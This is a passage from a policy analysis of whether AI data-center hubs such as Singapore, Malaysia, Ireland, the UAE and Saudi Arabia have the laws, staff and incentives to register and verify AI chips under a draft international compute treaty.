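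Singapore's timetable is slow compared with the 120 days the draft treaty allows for a first national register. Operators will need licenses by mid-2027, and the government will finalize the detailed requirements from 2027, according to the legal news service Singapore Law Watch. Companies get six months to apply once the law takes effect, and some told the ministry that this was too short. Even a government as organized as Singapore's would probably need its declaration law in place before the treaty took effect.

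### Malaysia controls chips on their way out

Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, has required a permit for every export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all clause for goods not on the official control list. The clause applies when an exporter knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods, and it requires at least 30 days' notice.

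That is more than double the 14 days' notice in the draft treaty. The treaty would also cover transfers inside the country, but a company can move a thousand chips from Johor to Kuala Lumpur without a Malaysian export permit. The rule also doesn't cover Chinese chips such as Huawei's. Most importantly, it doesn't apply to chips that arrive in Malaysia and stay there, which are the ones Malaysia would have to declare.

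Officials could estimate that number by subtraction. If 100,000 chips came in and the ministry issued permits for 10,000 to leave, about 90,000 should still be in the country, minus any that owners had scrapped. The government would have to create its own import category for AI servers, because international customs codes do not separate them from other computers. Smuggled chips would also stay in the total after leaving the country, so the estimate would be too high in the cases that other countries care about.

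Energy law might be a better guide to where the chips are. The Energy Efficiency and Conservation Act 2024 requires companies that use at least 21,600 gigajoules of energy a year to appoint an energy manager and report to the Energy Commission. That threshold equals 6 gigawatt-hours a year, or a steady draw of about 685 kilowatts. With an allowance for cooling, roughly 400 H100s at full power would reach it, far fewer than would trigger Singapore's license requirement.

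This law covers Johor and the rest of Peninsular Malaysia, but not Sabah or Sarawak. Its threshold is based on energy a site has already used, so a hall full of newly installed chips could stay below it for months. That is a drawback in a place growing as fast as Johor.

The communications regulator, MCMC, has a broader power under section 73 of Malaysia's communications law, which lets it demand information relevant to its functions. Cloud companies have needed a license under that law since 2022. Whether a count of AI chips is relevant to regulating communications is debatable, and a company unwilling to provide one would contest the demand on that ground.

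The Malaysian government also consulted on an AI Governance Bill in July 2026. How useful it could be for a compute treaty depends on whether its duties apply to AI systems or to hardware. AI laws usually regulate companies that develop or use AI systems, as the European Union's AI Act does. A company that rents out bare servers may do neither, so such a law might not cover it. Adding a short chapter on hardware while a bill can still be amended would be much easier than starting a separate law.

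Malaysia also has to decide which part of government would be in charge. At the federal level, the trade and digital ministries share a data center task force, the investment agency MIDA handles incentives, and the Energy Commission oversees the power supply. Johor has had its own committee since 2024 to examine how much land, power and water each project needs. It turned down nearly 30 percent of applications in its first few months.

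Johor's committee is powerful before construction, because developers cannot build without local planning permission. It has much less influence over which servers tenants install years later. Its files would still be useful, because they probably describe the sites and developers in more detail than a federal ministry could quickly reproduce.

The constitution favors the federal government here. Trade, industry and communications are federal matters, while land and local government belong to the states. Article 76 allows the federal Parliament to legislate even on state matters to carry out a treaty, as long as it consults the states first. Johor could therefore object to a declaration law but could not veto it. A statute would have only a limited effect on how promptly Johor's officials cooperate.

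### Ireland knows about the electricity

Ireland's best starting point is the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year. They must report their location, owner, operator, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use. The rule covers much smaller sites than Singapore's, but 500 kilowatts is still enough to run about 385 H100s, 24 times the limit in the strictest treaty draft. The reports include a measure of server capacity, but not the number or type of AI chips. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

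The Irish energy regulator's December 2025 policy requires new data centers, as a condition of connecting to the grid, to provide generation or storage that matches their demand and to report on their renewable energy and emissions. This gives the state strong leverage over anyone who wants a new connection. As in Johor, that leverage weakens once the data center is connected, and the policy does little about data centers that already have a connection.

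Planning files describe buildings, and the Environmental Protection Agency licenses sites with large banks of backup generators. Its inspectors can enter those sites to check emissions and would almost certainly notice that a building was full of servers, but they have no authority to open the racks and count chips.

The EU's AI Act requires developers, not data centers, to report on compute. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the developer's technical documentation must cover the computing resources used. These duties apply wherever the training took place. The notification threshold is also ten times the level at which the draft treaty would prohibit a training run.

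Ireland's own role under the AI Act is limited. In February 2026, the government published the outline of a bill that would create an AI Office of Ireland and divide enforcement among existing regulators. But only the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Irish officials would have to ask the Commission about a training run in Dublin, and the Commission might know how much computation the run used but not which data center it ran in.

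The Statistics Act 1993 also limits how Ireland can use some of the information it holds. What companies tell the Central Statistics Office may be used only for statistics, so the office could not simply pass individual companies' answers to a treaty authority. Statisticians would have good reason to resist changing this rule, since it is part of the reason companies answer their questions.

Ireland would therefore need a new Act. Under Article 29.6 of its constitution, an international agreement becomes part of domestic law only as far as the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, decides. The EU would also be involved if the Act overlapped with its rules on energy reporting or AI.

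### The Gulf states can legislate quickly, but not everywhere at once

The governments of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar can make law by decree, without the parliamentary fight that might delay an Irish bill. They could also get chip counts without a statute from companies they own, such as Humain. That would not work for Amazon or Microsoft, and even for state-owned companies, an owner's request is a poor substitute for a law that punishes false answers.

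In the UAE, the main legal complication is the free zones, which have their own licensing authorities and often lighter rules for foreign companies. Two of them, Abu Dhabi's ADGM and Dubai's DIFC, are financial free zones, so they are also exempt from federal civil and commercial law and have their own courts and regulators. Federal criminal law still applies in both.

This matters even for clusters outside these zones. A company registered in ADGM could own chips in a data center elsewhere in Abu Dhabi. If a federal decree placed the duty to declare on the owner and treated it as ordinary commercial regulation, the company could argue that the decree didn't apply to it. The decree would be harder to challenge if it placed the duty on whoever operates the chips at their physical location and made failure to declare a criminal offense.

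The UAE has left gaps of this kind before. Its federal data protection law of 2021 does not apply to companies in free zones that have their own data protection rules. This may work well enough for privacy, where the zones have similar rules, but if each zone kept its own chip register, someone would have to combine them into a national register and remove double counting. Qatar would face a smaller version of this problem because its financial center also has its own civil and commercial laws.

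In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, CST, published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow "data embassies," data centers on Saudi soil where foreign law would apply. The draft describes three types. In a private hub, a foreign government would have a data center for its own use, with privileges set by an agreement between the two states. In an extended hub, an operator would serve customers under the foreign state's law. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' content under the law of a designated foreign state.

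Data embassies already exist on a small scale. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a Luxembourg data center, under a 2017 agreement that makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonia's permission. This matters little for a few racks of land registry files. But if a private hub in Saudi Arabia with 50,000 AI chips had the same protection, Saudi Arabia would have a duty to declare chips that its own officials had no right to see.

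The conflict is avoidable. A customer who wants foreign law to protect its data doesn't obviously need that law to hide how many chips are in the building. Saudi Arabia could write a chip count and inspection rights into each agreement without touching the data. This seems feasible for extended and virtual hubs. A foreign government with its own private hub would be harder to persuade, particularly if it had chosen Saudi Arabia for the secrecy.

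American export law already requires two Gulf companies to report to Washington on some of their chips. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved large chip exports to G42 and Humain on the condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. A Gulf authority could ask for the same reports, which would save the companies work. But the duty comes from an export license, so it could disappear if American policy changed, and it doesn't cover chips from other countries.

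### How the legal thresholds compare

The table converts the main size thresholds into H100s at 1.3 kilowatts of IT power each. It assumes that a site holds only AI chips, which is rare, and the Malaysian figure also assumes that the chips run at full power all year.

| Rule | Who has to register or report | Threshold | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Owners of compute clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 |
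| EU energy reporting, which covers Ireland | Owners and operators of data centers | 500 kilowatts of IT power | 385 |
| Malaysia's energy efficiency law | Large users of energy | 21,600 gigajoules a year | 400 |
| Singapore's data center license | Operators of data centers | 3 megawatts of IT power | 2,300 |
| Singapore's security license | Data centers that serve outside customers | 10 megawatts of IT power | 7,700 |

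Singapore has the most thorough data center law but also the highest thresholds, so Ireland and Malaysia should have records of many small sites of a kind that Singapore doesn't license. Lowering a threshold from 3 megawatts to 21 kilowatts would not turn any of these rules into a compute declaration, because it would bring in thousands of ordinary server rooms and still leave out the number of chips. A declaration law has to be based on chips and require whoever operates them to declare them.

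The voluntary counts of large data centers and models in Scher and colleagues' gentler route would need much less new law. Ireland could probably count its large data centers from the European energy reports, and Singapore could use its license files after mid-2027. Malaysia could make a rough count from energy records, and the Gulf governments could ask the few companies that own most of their data centers. None of these records would show the number of large models.

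### What each would still have to enact

Singapore would need the fewest legal changes to set up a full chip register. It could amend the Digital Infrastructure Act to cover anyone who operates AI chips above the treaty's threshold, whatever their revenue and whoever owns the building. The amendment would have to cover own-use, university and government clusters, and let officers enter a site to check the chip count. Judging by the present law, drafting and industry consultation would probably take longer than the vote.

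Malaysia already requires permits for chips that leave the country, but it would need a federal law covering chips inside it. It would also have to name one national authority and require other federal agencies and the state of Johor to share their records with it. Ireland would need an Act that creates nearly all of the necessary powers, though it could reuse the list of sites from energy reporting. In the Gulf states, a short decree might be enough if it expressly covered free zones, state-owned companies and data embassies, though state ownership would make the decree harder to enforce.

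The hub states would also all have to admit foreign inspectors, within 24 hours for a challenge inspection under the draft treaty. If an operator refuses and officials need a warrant, getting one could take up much of that time. To reduce the delay, a law could make access a condition of operating a declared cluster, or provide for a judge to hear warrant requests at short notice. Such a condition wouldn't cover hidden clusters, so officials would still need the power to enter undeclared sites.

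The power to share declarations with other governments may be the hardest part to enact. Companies usually give regulators commercial details on the understanding that these will stay within the government. Under the draft treaty, every declaration goes to Washington and Beijing, so an Irish law would have to compel American companies to reveal the location and size of their clusters to the Chinese government. The companies would have strong reasons to fight such a law in court.

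## Staff and technical means to check declarations

A law can require operators to submit declarations, but somebody in the host state has to check them. Whether a small hub has enough officials to do this depends on the workload, so it makes sense to estimate that before looking at the staff.

### How many people the checking would take

Suppose a hub has 70 data centers, about as many as Singapore, and in each one, five operators have clusters large enough to declare. Each operator updates its declaration every quarter. If an official needs 10 hours to check an update, the 1,400 updates take 14,000 hours a year. Suppose officials also inspect half the sites every year, and each inspection takes 200 hours, including preparation and the report. That adds 7,000 hours, for a total of 21,000. One person works about 1,600 hours a year, so the hub would need about 13 people to do this work.

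This estimate is only illustrative. With no treaty in force, all of the inputs are guesses. The table shows what happens when they change.

| Assumptions | Hours a year | People |
|---|---|---|
| One declaration per site, checked once a year, no inspections | 700 | less than 1 |
| Base case | 21,000 | 13 |
| Base case, but inspecting every site every year | 28,000 | 18 |
| Base case, plus one transfer notice per operator per week, at 2 hours each | 57,400 | 36 |
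| Base case, but 20 declarations per site | 63,000 | 39 |
| 20 declarations per site, at 20 hours per update | 119,000 | 74 |

The first row resembles the gentler route that Scher and colleagues describe, and one official could handle it part-time. After that, the number of declarations per site matters most, and it depends mainly on the treaty's threshold. With a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, a data center that rents out space could easily have 20 tenants that need to declare. Transfer notices could nearly triple the staff needed in the base case, although software could probably handle most of the routine ones.

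The first few months would be harder than any later year. If officials need 40 hours to check each first declaration, because they have to learn what the site contains, 350 declarations would take 14,000 hours. One person works about 525 hours in the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for the first register, so the authority would need 27 people, twice its normal staff, before it had time to train anyone.

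Two hundred hours per inspection should be enough even for a building with thousands of racks, because inspectors only need to open a random sample. If 1 percent of the racks differ from the inventory, the chance that a sample of n racks misses all of them is about 0.99^n. That chance falls below 5 percent at about 300 racks, whether the building has 3,000 racks or 30,000. At 10 minutes per rack, checking 300 takes 50 hours. If 10 percent of the racks differ, a sample of about 30 is enough. Sampling can't reveal chips in a different building, though, and the estimate includes no time to search for undeclared clusters. It also leaves out managers, lawyers and computer support, which could add another 50 percent to the total.

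### A comparison with Britain's chemical declarations

Britain has done similar work since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires states to declare certain industrial chemicals. Its national authority, a unit in the energy department, deals with about 350 organizations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The base case happens to have the same number of declarations.

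The British authority's workload is light for the number of organizations that report to it. In 2025, 253 organizations sent figures that the authority used only to calculate national totals. At most 76 made fuller declarations about the previous year, mainly plants that produce large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals. The international inspectorate, the OPCW, carried out five inspections in Britain in 2025 and has never done more than 12 there in one year. OPCW inspectors verify the declarations, so British officials mainly have to arrange access for the inspectors and accompany them.

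With 350 declarations checked once a year and five inspections, the formula gives 4,500 hours, or about three people. The annual report gives no staff number, so it doesn't establish whether 10 hours per declaration is realistic. The base case is demanding by the standards of an established treaty, since it has four times as many checks and seven times as many inspections as the report shows. A treaty that copied the chemical rules more closely would need fewer people.

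The comparison is too favorable in one respect. The number of British organizations declaring organic chemical production fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, so the authority has had many years to get to know a shrinking industry. It also has a secure online database for companies' filings, whereas a compute authority in Johor's position would be building its database while the number of chips doubled.

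### The staff that hub governments already have

Singapore's government is well staffed. The Singapore Ministry of Finance (2025) planned for 1,087 people at the communications regulator, IMDA, in the 2025 financial year. Thirteen people would be 1.2 percent of that. IMDA also regulates telecommunications and the media, protects personal data and promotes the digital economy, so most of its staff don't work on data centers. But other agencies have relevant staff. According to the Government of Singapore's *Revenue and Expenditure Estimates* (2026), the Cyber Security Agency has 470 posts for 2026. The agency that builds the government's own computer systems had about 4,000 in the previous year's plan.

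Money is even less of a problem. The Cyber Security Agency budgets about S$197,000 per post for staff. At that rate, 13 people would cost S$2.6 million a year, or 0.3 percent of IMDA's S$844 million budget for 2026. That is roughly the price of 64 H100s. Even the 74 people in the table's last row would cost less than 2 percent of IMDA's budget. But that budget is about a fifth smaller than the year before, so new posts may face stiffer competition for funding even though the percentages are small.

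The premise fits Ireland better, at least for its newest body, the AI Office of Ireland. The bill that the government outlined in February became law on July 21, 2026, and set up the office. In May the office had only a "skeleton staff," according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026). It is small partly by choice, since existing regulators do most of the enforcement under what *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026) calls a "distributed model."

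Those existing regulators have not necessarily received more money. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked nine public bodies gaining powers under the AI Act about their budgets, and seven replied that they had no additional funding, according to Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*. One of the nine was the Environmental Protection Agency, whose inspectors already visit data centers to check generators. Its duties under the AI Act concern fundamental rights, so the lack of extra funding suggests how Ireland funds new tasks but does not measure the agency's inspection staff.

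Ireland can expand a regulator when it wants to. Its data protection regulator grew from 213 to 251 people during 2024, according to Euronews' *Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role* (2025). The utilities regulator, CRU, is due to grow from 197 to 263, as Murray reports in *Leading Ireland’s regulatory landscape*, an interview with its new chair. The 66 extra posts are five times the base case, but CRU is hiring for grid investment worth up to €18.9 billion, offshore wind, an energy price crisis and gas safety, so it has no obvious spare staff to count chips.

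Malaysia's National AI Office is also new. The government launched it in December 2024 inside MyDIGITAL Corporation, a government company, and planned to make it a permanent agency on July 28, 2026. It works on AI policy, governance and training. The trade ministry, MITI, is better suited to keep a chip register because its officers already handle permits for AI chips leaving the country.

In the Gulf, the most likely candidates to check declarations are the communications regulators and, in Saudi Arabia, the data and AI authority, SDAIA. Comparable headcounts for these bodies and the Malaysian ones are hard to find. These agencies may have few staff to spare, but that has not been established.

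Johor and the Klang Valley in Malaysia had 49 data centers between them in 2024. Under the base-case assumptions, checking them all would take about nine people, and checking Johor's 12 alone would take about two. The real number would be higher because Johor's sites are unusually large and have multiplied since then. A government that serves 34 million people can find nine officials, but it may have more trouble finding ones who understand the declarations.

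### People who can read a chip inventory

Officials need to know how data centers work to check a declaration. The cloud company's servers, with 4,000 H100s in a rented hall, should draw about 5.2 megawatts. Suppose the landlord's meters show 8. The extra 2.8 megawatts could run more than 2,000 undeclared H100s, but they could also be going to ordinary servers or to a newer type of chip that someone entered wrongly on the form. An official who normally handles company filings might not notice the discrepancy, while an engineer who has worked in a data center could probably narrow down the cause in a day with a floor plan and a few photographs.

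The authority also needs staff who can read a wiring diagram and decide whether separate groups of chips count as one cluster. Two groups of 12 H100s are each below the draft treaty's threshold, but if they can work together on one task, they form a cluster of 24 and the owner has to declare it. Not everyone needs this skill, since clerks can chase late declarations and compare serial numbers, and lawyers can deal with refusals. If a third of the 13 people in the base case need an engineering background, the hub has to find four or five.

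The existing AI bodies mostly employ people with skills other than those needed to check declarations. Singapore's AI Safety Institute is a partnership between IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The center has had a S$50 million grant for its work since October 2022, and one of its aims is to train 100 researchers, according to the institute's *About Us*. That funding is generous, but the institute tests AI models, checking, for example, whether they are safe in languages other than English and whether AI agents leak data. Its researchers could help interpret what a cluster can do, but counting the hardware in its racks is a different job.

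Ireland's AI Office also focuses on how companies use AI. Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, has a background in regulation, having come from the Medical Council and once worked at the utilities regulator. One of the office's tasks is to give other Irish regulators central access to technical expertise, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). If the office hires a few hardware engineers, a compute authority could borrow them under the same arrangement.

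Irish regulators say they still need technical skills. Dale Sunderland of the data protection regulator told a conference in May that his organization needed "both staff and technical expertise." A parliamentary committee has recommended making the government's AI Advisory Council permanent and funding it, according to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*. The council's members have been advising the state as unpaid volunteers.

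Malaysia sought outside expertise when it began work on its AI Governance Bill. MyDIGITAL Corporation's *Request for Proposal (RFP)* invited firms to bid by April 14, 2026, for a contract to support the bill from start to finish. The contractor would advise on AI regulation, review existing Malaysian laws, help with drafting, run consultations and analyze whether the bill was practical. It would also have to bring in a law firm and appoint a team leader with at least 10 to 15 years of experience in designing or drafting laws.

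The contract is only modest evidence of weak capacity, because governments often hire consultants for new subjects and Malaysian officials remained in charge of this bill. It suggests that the digital ministry did not have enough people who knew both AI and legislative drafting, or could not free them in time. The ministry held its public consultation in July, at most three and a half months after the bidding deadline, so a contractor had little time to train officials. Even if a consultant drafts a good statute, a register needs staff who remain to handle its quarterly updates. The published criteria for bidders also don't require knowledge of chips or data centers, so a declaration law would need a different team.

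### What governments have trouble seeing

The meter data that Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) receives has no category for data centers. To produce figures on their electricity use, its statisticians look for operators' names in the data, consult industry reports and the internet, and work out what business each of the customers with the highest consumption is in.

This seems to work well for a national total, because a few large sites use most of the electricity. It would work badly for a chip register, because an unfamiliar company with a modest electricity bill would pass all these checks, and 16 H100s use only about as much power as 20 American homes. The Irish state has more information than its statisticians do, since EU energy rules require data centers above 500 kilowatts to report. But a compute authority looking for smaller clusters would probably start with the same name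 searches.

Singapore and Malaysia have more direct experience of losing track of chips. In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging they had misled server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. Prosecutors valued the transactions at about $390 million. The following month, the law minister, K. Shanmugam, said Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia. He said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

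Singapore's police opened the investigation after an anonymous tip. The court adjourned the case more than once in 2025, partly because investigators were waiting for information from abroad, and did not rule on the charges that year. The men have been charged but not convicted, so the case does not establish whether any chips were diverted, or how many.

Malaysia's trade ministry said in March 2025 that it would look into the same servers. In June, after the press reported that Chinese engineers had trained AI models on rented servers in Malaysian data centers, the ministry began checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. Renting computing time from abroad is not in itself illegal in Malaysia. Neither inquiry had led to charges when the ministry introduced its export permit for AI chips in July 2025.

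In these cases, the first information came from outside the ordinary work of government. In Singapore it came from a tip, and in Malaysia it came from journalists and another country's prosecutors. Analysts at Epoch AI also drew attention to the trade data on chips passing through Malaysia to China. Having more officials to read declarations would not have uncovered these cases, because no declarations existed. For the same reason, the cases are weak evidence about how the two governments would perform with a register.

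A register might have helped in the Singapore case. If Dell and Supermicro had reported the sales and the buyers had been obliged to declare the servers, the authority could have seen within one quarter that equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars was missing from the register. Comparing the sales records with the register takes a few hours of work once the records arrive. It is harder to get records from suppliers in another country and then learn from a third country where the servers went, and Singapore's investigators had to wait even though they had an active criminal case.

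Another inexpensive measure would be a telephone line for tips, with someone qualified to assess them. This might uncover more undeclared chips than hiring several extra reviewers would. It would work best where employees trust the law to protect them. Foreign workers whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer may be less likely to have that trust.

### Pay, secrecy and the operators' expertise

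If a hub needs only four or five engineers, a shortage of people is unlikely to stop it. At AMRO's figure of 30 to 50 jobs per site, a hub with 70 data centers would have 2,100 to 3,500 data center workers, but nearly all of them work for the companies that would have to declare their compute.

Pay makes it harder, though probably not impossible, for regulators to hire technical staff. AI researchers can earn far more at a company than at any regulator, but a compute authority mostly needs experienced data center technicians and network engineers, who are less expensive. Singapore's budget for cybersecurity posts suggests that it already pays specialists well. Irish regulators have less freedom because they need government approval for posts and salaries. A pay exception for five engineers would cost very little, but other public employees might reasonably ask for the same.

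Secrecy could be a tighter limit. Companies would want the national register kept from competitors, and governments would want it kept from hostile states. The Iranian attacks on data centers in March give the UAE particular reason to treat the register as a military secret. Officials who handle it would need security vetting, which could take up much of the time allowed for the first register. Foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of the population in the UAE and Qatar, so if those governments cleared only citizens, they would exclude most engineers in each country.

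In a small industry, an engineer who leaves a data center company for the authority will soon be checking former colleagues, and may hope to return to the company at a higher salary. Barring staff from inspecting a recent employer is sensible, but in a team of five it could leave nobody qualified to visit the largest operator. Sharing inspectors with other states would ease this.

The authority depends most on operators for explanations. When meter readings don't match the inventory, it will normally ask the company why, and the company will know its equipment better than any official. Most explanations will be true. To recognize a false one, the authority needs either its own engineer or evidence that the operator didn't supply, such as the manufacturer's delivery records. Such evidence is particularly valuable in the Gulf states, where local experts often work for a state-owned company.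 Two engineers with a complete list of deliveries could probably find more missing chips than 30 clerks with only the operators' declarations.

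## Why host governments might resist or welcome declarations

A government can have a good law and enough engineers and still prefer not to know what is in its data centers. Ireland made a roughly similar choice over tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered it to collect €13 billion from Apple. The Irish tax authority could easily have sent the bill, but the government joined Apple in fighting the order in court until they lost in 2024. The government apparently valued its reputation with investors and its control over its own tax rules more than the money.

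A compute treaty would differ from that case because Ireland would have chosen to join it. But how strictly any hub enforces a declaration law will still depend on what its government thinks it gains from data centers and whether reporting puts those gains at risk.

### What data centers bring in

The most useful estimates are for Malaysia, where AMRO calculates that only about 30 percent of the value added from building and equipping data centers stays in the country, mostly in construction. Servers, generators and much of the cooling equipment come from foreign manufacturers. AMRO therefore calls domestic value added "relatively limited" at this stage. Once a data center opens, however, about 70 percent of the value added in operating spending stays in Malaysia, mainly as rent and utility payments.

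Suppose a company spends $1 billion to build a data center in Malaysia and then $50 million a year to run it. Malaysia would get roughly $300 million during construction and $35 million a year afterward, so the data center would have to run for almost nine years to bring in as much as its construction did. For an AI data center, Malaysia's share of the $1 billion is probably well under 30 percent, because imported chips make up so much of the cost.

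These figures suggest that objections to a declaration law in Malaysia would come mainly from landlords and the power company. Few of the gains are permanent jobs, and much of the continuing income goes to these businesses, which need the buildings to be full. A chip count would matter to them only if it drove tenants away.

In Ireland and Singapore the gains are larger but harder to attribute to the data centers themselves. Microsoft's and Google's campuses near Dublin help make Ireland the top exporter of information and communications services in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to RTÉ's *Government warned of rising household bills as data centres strain grid* (2025). Singapore's digital economy was worth S$144.1 billion in 2025, or 19.3 percent of GDP, AsiaOne reports. Much of that activity would survive without local data centers, so the total is only an upper limit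 on what depends on them.

Tax revenue gives Irish ministers another reason for caution. Corporation tax raised about €28 billion in 2024, excluding the back taxes recovered from Apple, and ten corporate groups paid more than half of it. Several of the large technology companies that would have to file declarations are among the biggest taxpayers, so a minister would hesitate to start a public dispute with one of them, even though these companies owe tax because they book profits in Ireland and their data centers add little to the bill.

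Gulf governments want large AI campuses to bring in income, make their economies less dependent on oil, and raise their political standing. When OpenAI relies on a data center in Abu Dhabi, an American company gains an interest in the UAE's security, and the UAE has probably valued that interest more since the Iranian attacks in March. A treaty could add to the Gulf states' standing if it made them indispensable to verification, but could reduce it if inspectors treated them as suspects.

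### What they cost

Data centers burden Ireland mostly by straining its power grid. In a confidential memo of November 2024, the head of the public spending department warned ministers that the state had bought emergency generating capacity outside the normal market, at a cost to taxpayers and bill payers. Lynn Boylan, an Irish member of the European Parliament, obtained the memo through a freedom of information request, according to RTÉ. The official attributed the growth in electricity demand largely to data centers, but also mentioned population growth and electric heating and transport. In west Dublin, data centers had used up the capacity of a major new grid connection point before it was finished.

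Irish households pay some of the costs of data centers. Under the energy regulator's 2025 price review, grid charges on household bills were to rise by 8 to 21 percent over five years, while large energy users' charges were to fall by 14 percent. Ireland also risks fines of up to €20 billion if it misses its 2030 climate targets, although data centers would be only one cause. In May 2025 the top official at the environment department asked, "Is it housing or is it AI?" The prime minister rejected the comparison.

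Malaysia has more power to spare, but by December 2024 developers had applied for over 11,000 megawatts, about 40 percent of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. Water may be a more local problem. AMRO estimates that every 100 megawatts of data center capacity needs about 4.2 million liters of water a day, as much as 10,000 people use. At that rate, Johor's 1,110 megawatts would need as much as 110,000 people, or 2.6 percent of the state's population. The state can manage this, but it can strain the pipes in the few districts with data centers.

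Declaring chips would not reduce any of these burdens, but it could help a government answer voters who ask what they are getting for their water and electricity. The burdens also make each additional data center less valuable to the host, so the host would lose less if a reporting duty drove one away.

### What governments offer investors

Malaysia's offer is the easiest to put a price on. AMRO describes a scheme that lets a new data center company choose either a special tax rate of 10 or 15 percent, or an allowance that exempts income equal to 60 or 100 percent of its capital spending. The normal corporate rate is 24 percent. If all of the $1 billion in the example qualified for the full allowance, the company could save up to $240 million, not much less than the $300 million that the construction stage adds to the economy. This comparison somewhat overstates what Malaysia gives up, since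 some companies would not have come without the allowance. Under a separate program, Malaysia also exempts companies from import duties and grants them places for skilled foreign workers.

Ireland attracts data center owners with its general corporate tax rate of 12.5 percent, or 15 percent for the largest groups, and with political support. It has no special tax rate for data centers. When councillors in South Dublin voted to block further data centers, the planning minister overturned their decision because it conflicted with national policy.

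The Gulf states offer investors both low taxes and state capital. The UAE's standard corporate rate is 9 percent, some free zone income is untaxed, and large multinationals pay at least 15 percent. Saudi Arabia created a special economic zone for cloud computing in 2023. In 2025 Qatar announced a $1 billion program that refunds up to 40 percent of certain local costs for investors in technology and a few other industries. But state funds that will pay for half of a data center probably attract investors more than any of these incentives.

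Such incentives make governments reluctant to upset the companies they have paid to attract, but the incentives can also help with enforcement. Malaysia's allowance already has conditions on local staff, local suppliers and green technology. If an accurate chip declaration became another condition, a company that filed a false one could lose up to $240 million in the example above. By comparison, the largest fine in Singapore's new law for a company with no local customers is S$1 million.

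### When the promoter is also the inspector

In most hub states, the most likely national authority belongs to a ministry or agency that also promotes investment. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) issues the permits for AI chips leaving the country and oversees the investment agency, MIDA. Ireland's enterprise department set up the AI Office and also oversees IDA Ireland, which recruits foreign companies. An official in either ministry who found 1,000 of a company's chips missing would have colleagues trying to persuade that company to expand.

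Section 39(6) of the Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), introduced on September 8, requires the data center regulator, IMDA, to take the opinion of the Economic Development Board (EDB) into account when a license holder breaks certain investment commitments. The July draft contained the same duty. All the MPs supported the bill in October, so the duty is now law unless they amended the clause during the two-day debate.

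IMDA has to ask for the EDB's opinion only when it considers suspending or revoking a license, reducing the power a site may use, or changing the license's conditions because the company has not delivered promised economic benefits, such as investment or jobs. IMDA must consider that opinion but doesn't have to follow it. It could fine the company without asking the EDB, because the bill's separate section on fines doesn't require it to ask.

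This affects how Singapore should write a chip declaration into its licenses. If an operator offers a yearly chip count as one of the promises that win it scarce capacity, the EDB might get a say in whether the operator loses its license for a false count. Section 27 of the bill also lets IMDA impose any condition it chooses, and the EDB would have no say over a count required that way. The second route looks safer because an investment agency can help judge whether a company created the jobs it promised, but has no obvious expertise in missing chips.

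The EDB, Singapore's investment agency, also helps decide who gets a license. IMDA may consider an applicant's importance to the economy, and when it does, it has to consider the EDB's opinion. This is reasonable because Singapore has little land or power to spare, but it means IMDA will often police companies that the EDB favored from the start.

A ministry with mixed roles does not always enforce rules weakly. A ministry that knows an industry well may notice problems sooner. MDDI, the digital ministry, held firm on ownership reports when companies objected, but also told them that it aims to minimize their regulatory burden. A short yearly chip count is compatible with both positions, while requiring fourteen days' notice of every transfer would be much harder to reconcile with the aim of minimizing that burden.

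The conflict is sharpest in the Gulf, where the same people often lead both the AI companies and the government bodies responsible for AI. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, who is also prime minister, chairs both the state-owned AI company Humain and the board of the data and AI authority, SDAIA, which is one of the bodies that might check Humain's declarations. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42 and chairs the emirate's council on AI policy. Leaders like these can get an honest register quickly if they want one, but no official below them is in a position to produce one against their wishes. In that case, other parties to the treaty would need evidence from outside the country, such as suppliers' delivery records.

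### Scarce power and a clean reputation

A government risks less by making demands of investors when more of them want to build than its electricity supply can support. Suppose a reporting duty deters one applicant in ten. A host with a waiting list can give that applicant's place to the next company and lose only the difference in value between the two investments, whereas a host with spare capacity loses the whole investment.

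Singapore would mind less than most host states if a few companies moved elsewhere. Tan Kiat How, the minister who took the bill through Parliament, told MPs that "we are not seeking to attract every megawatt of data centre capacity we can," according to Lee. Some MPs still worried that new rules would send investment to regional rivals.

Malaysia is closer to Singapore's position than its fast growth suggests. By December 2024, developers had applied for 11,000 megawatts, nearly twice the 5,900 covered by supply agreements. In principle, developers could have withdrawn over 40 percent of the requested capacity without leaving any contracted power unused. The real margin is smaller, since developers often apply for more than they will build.

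Malaysia also has its own reason to want a chip count. w.media's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament in February 2026 that the government had stopped approving data centers whose developers only wanted cheap power and water, while applications that brought advanced technology and AI were "easily approved." It also reports that experts disagreed about what this meant in practice. If the policy is real, developers have a strong incentive to call any project an AI data center, and a register of chips would let the government check these claims.

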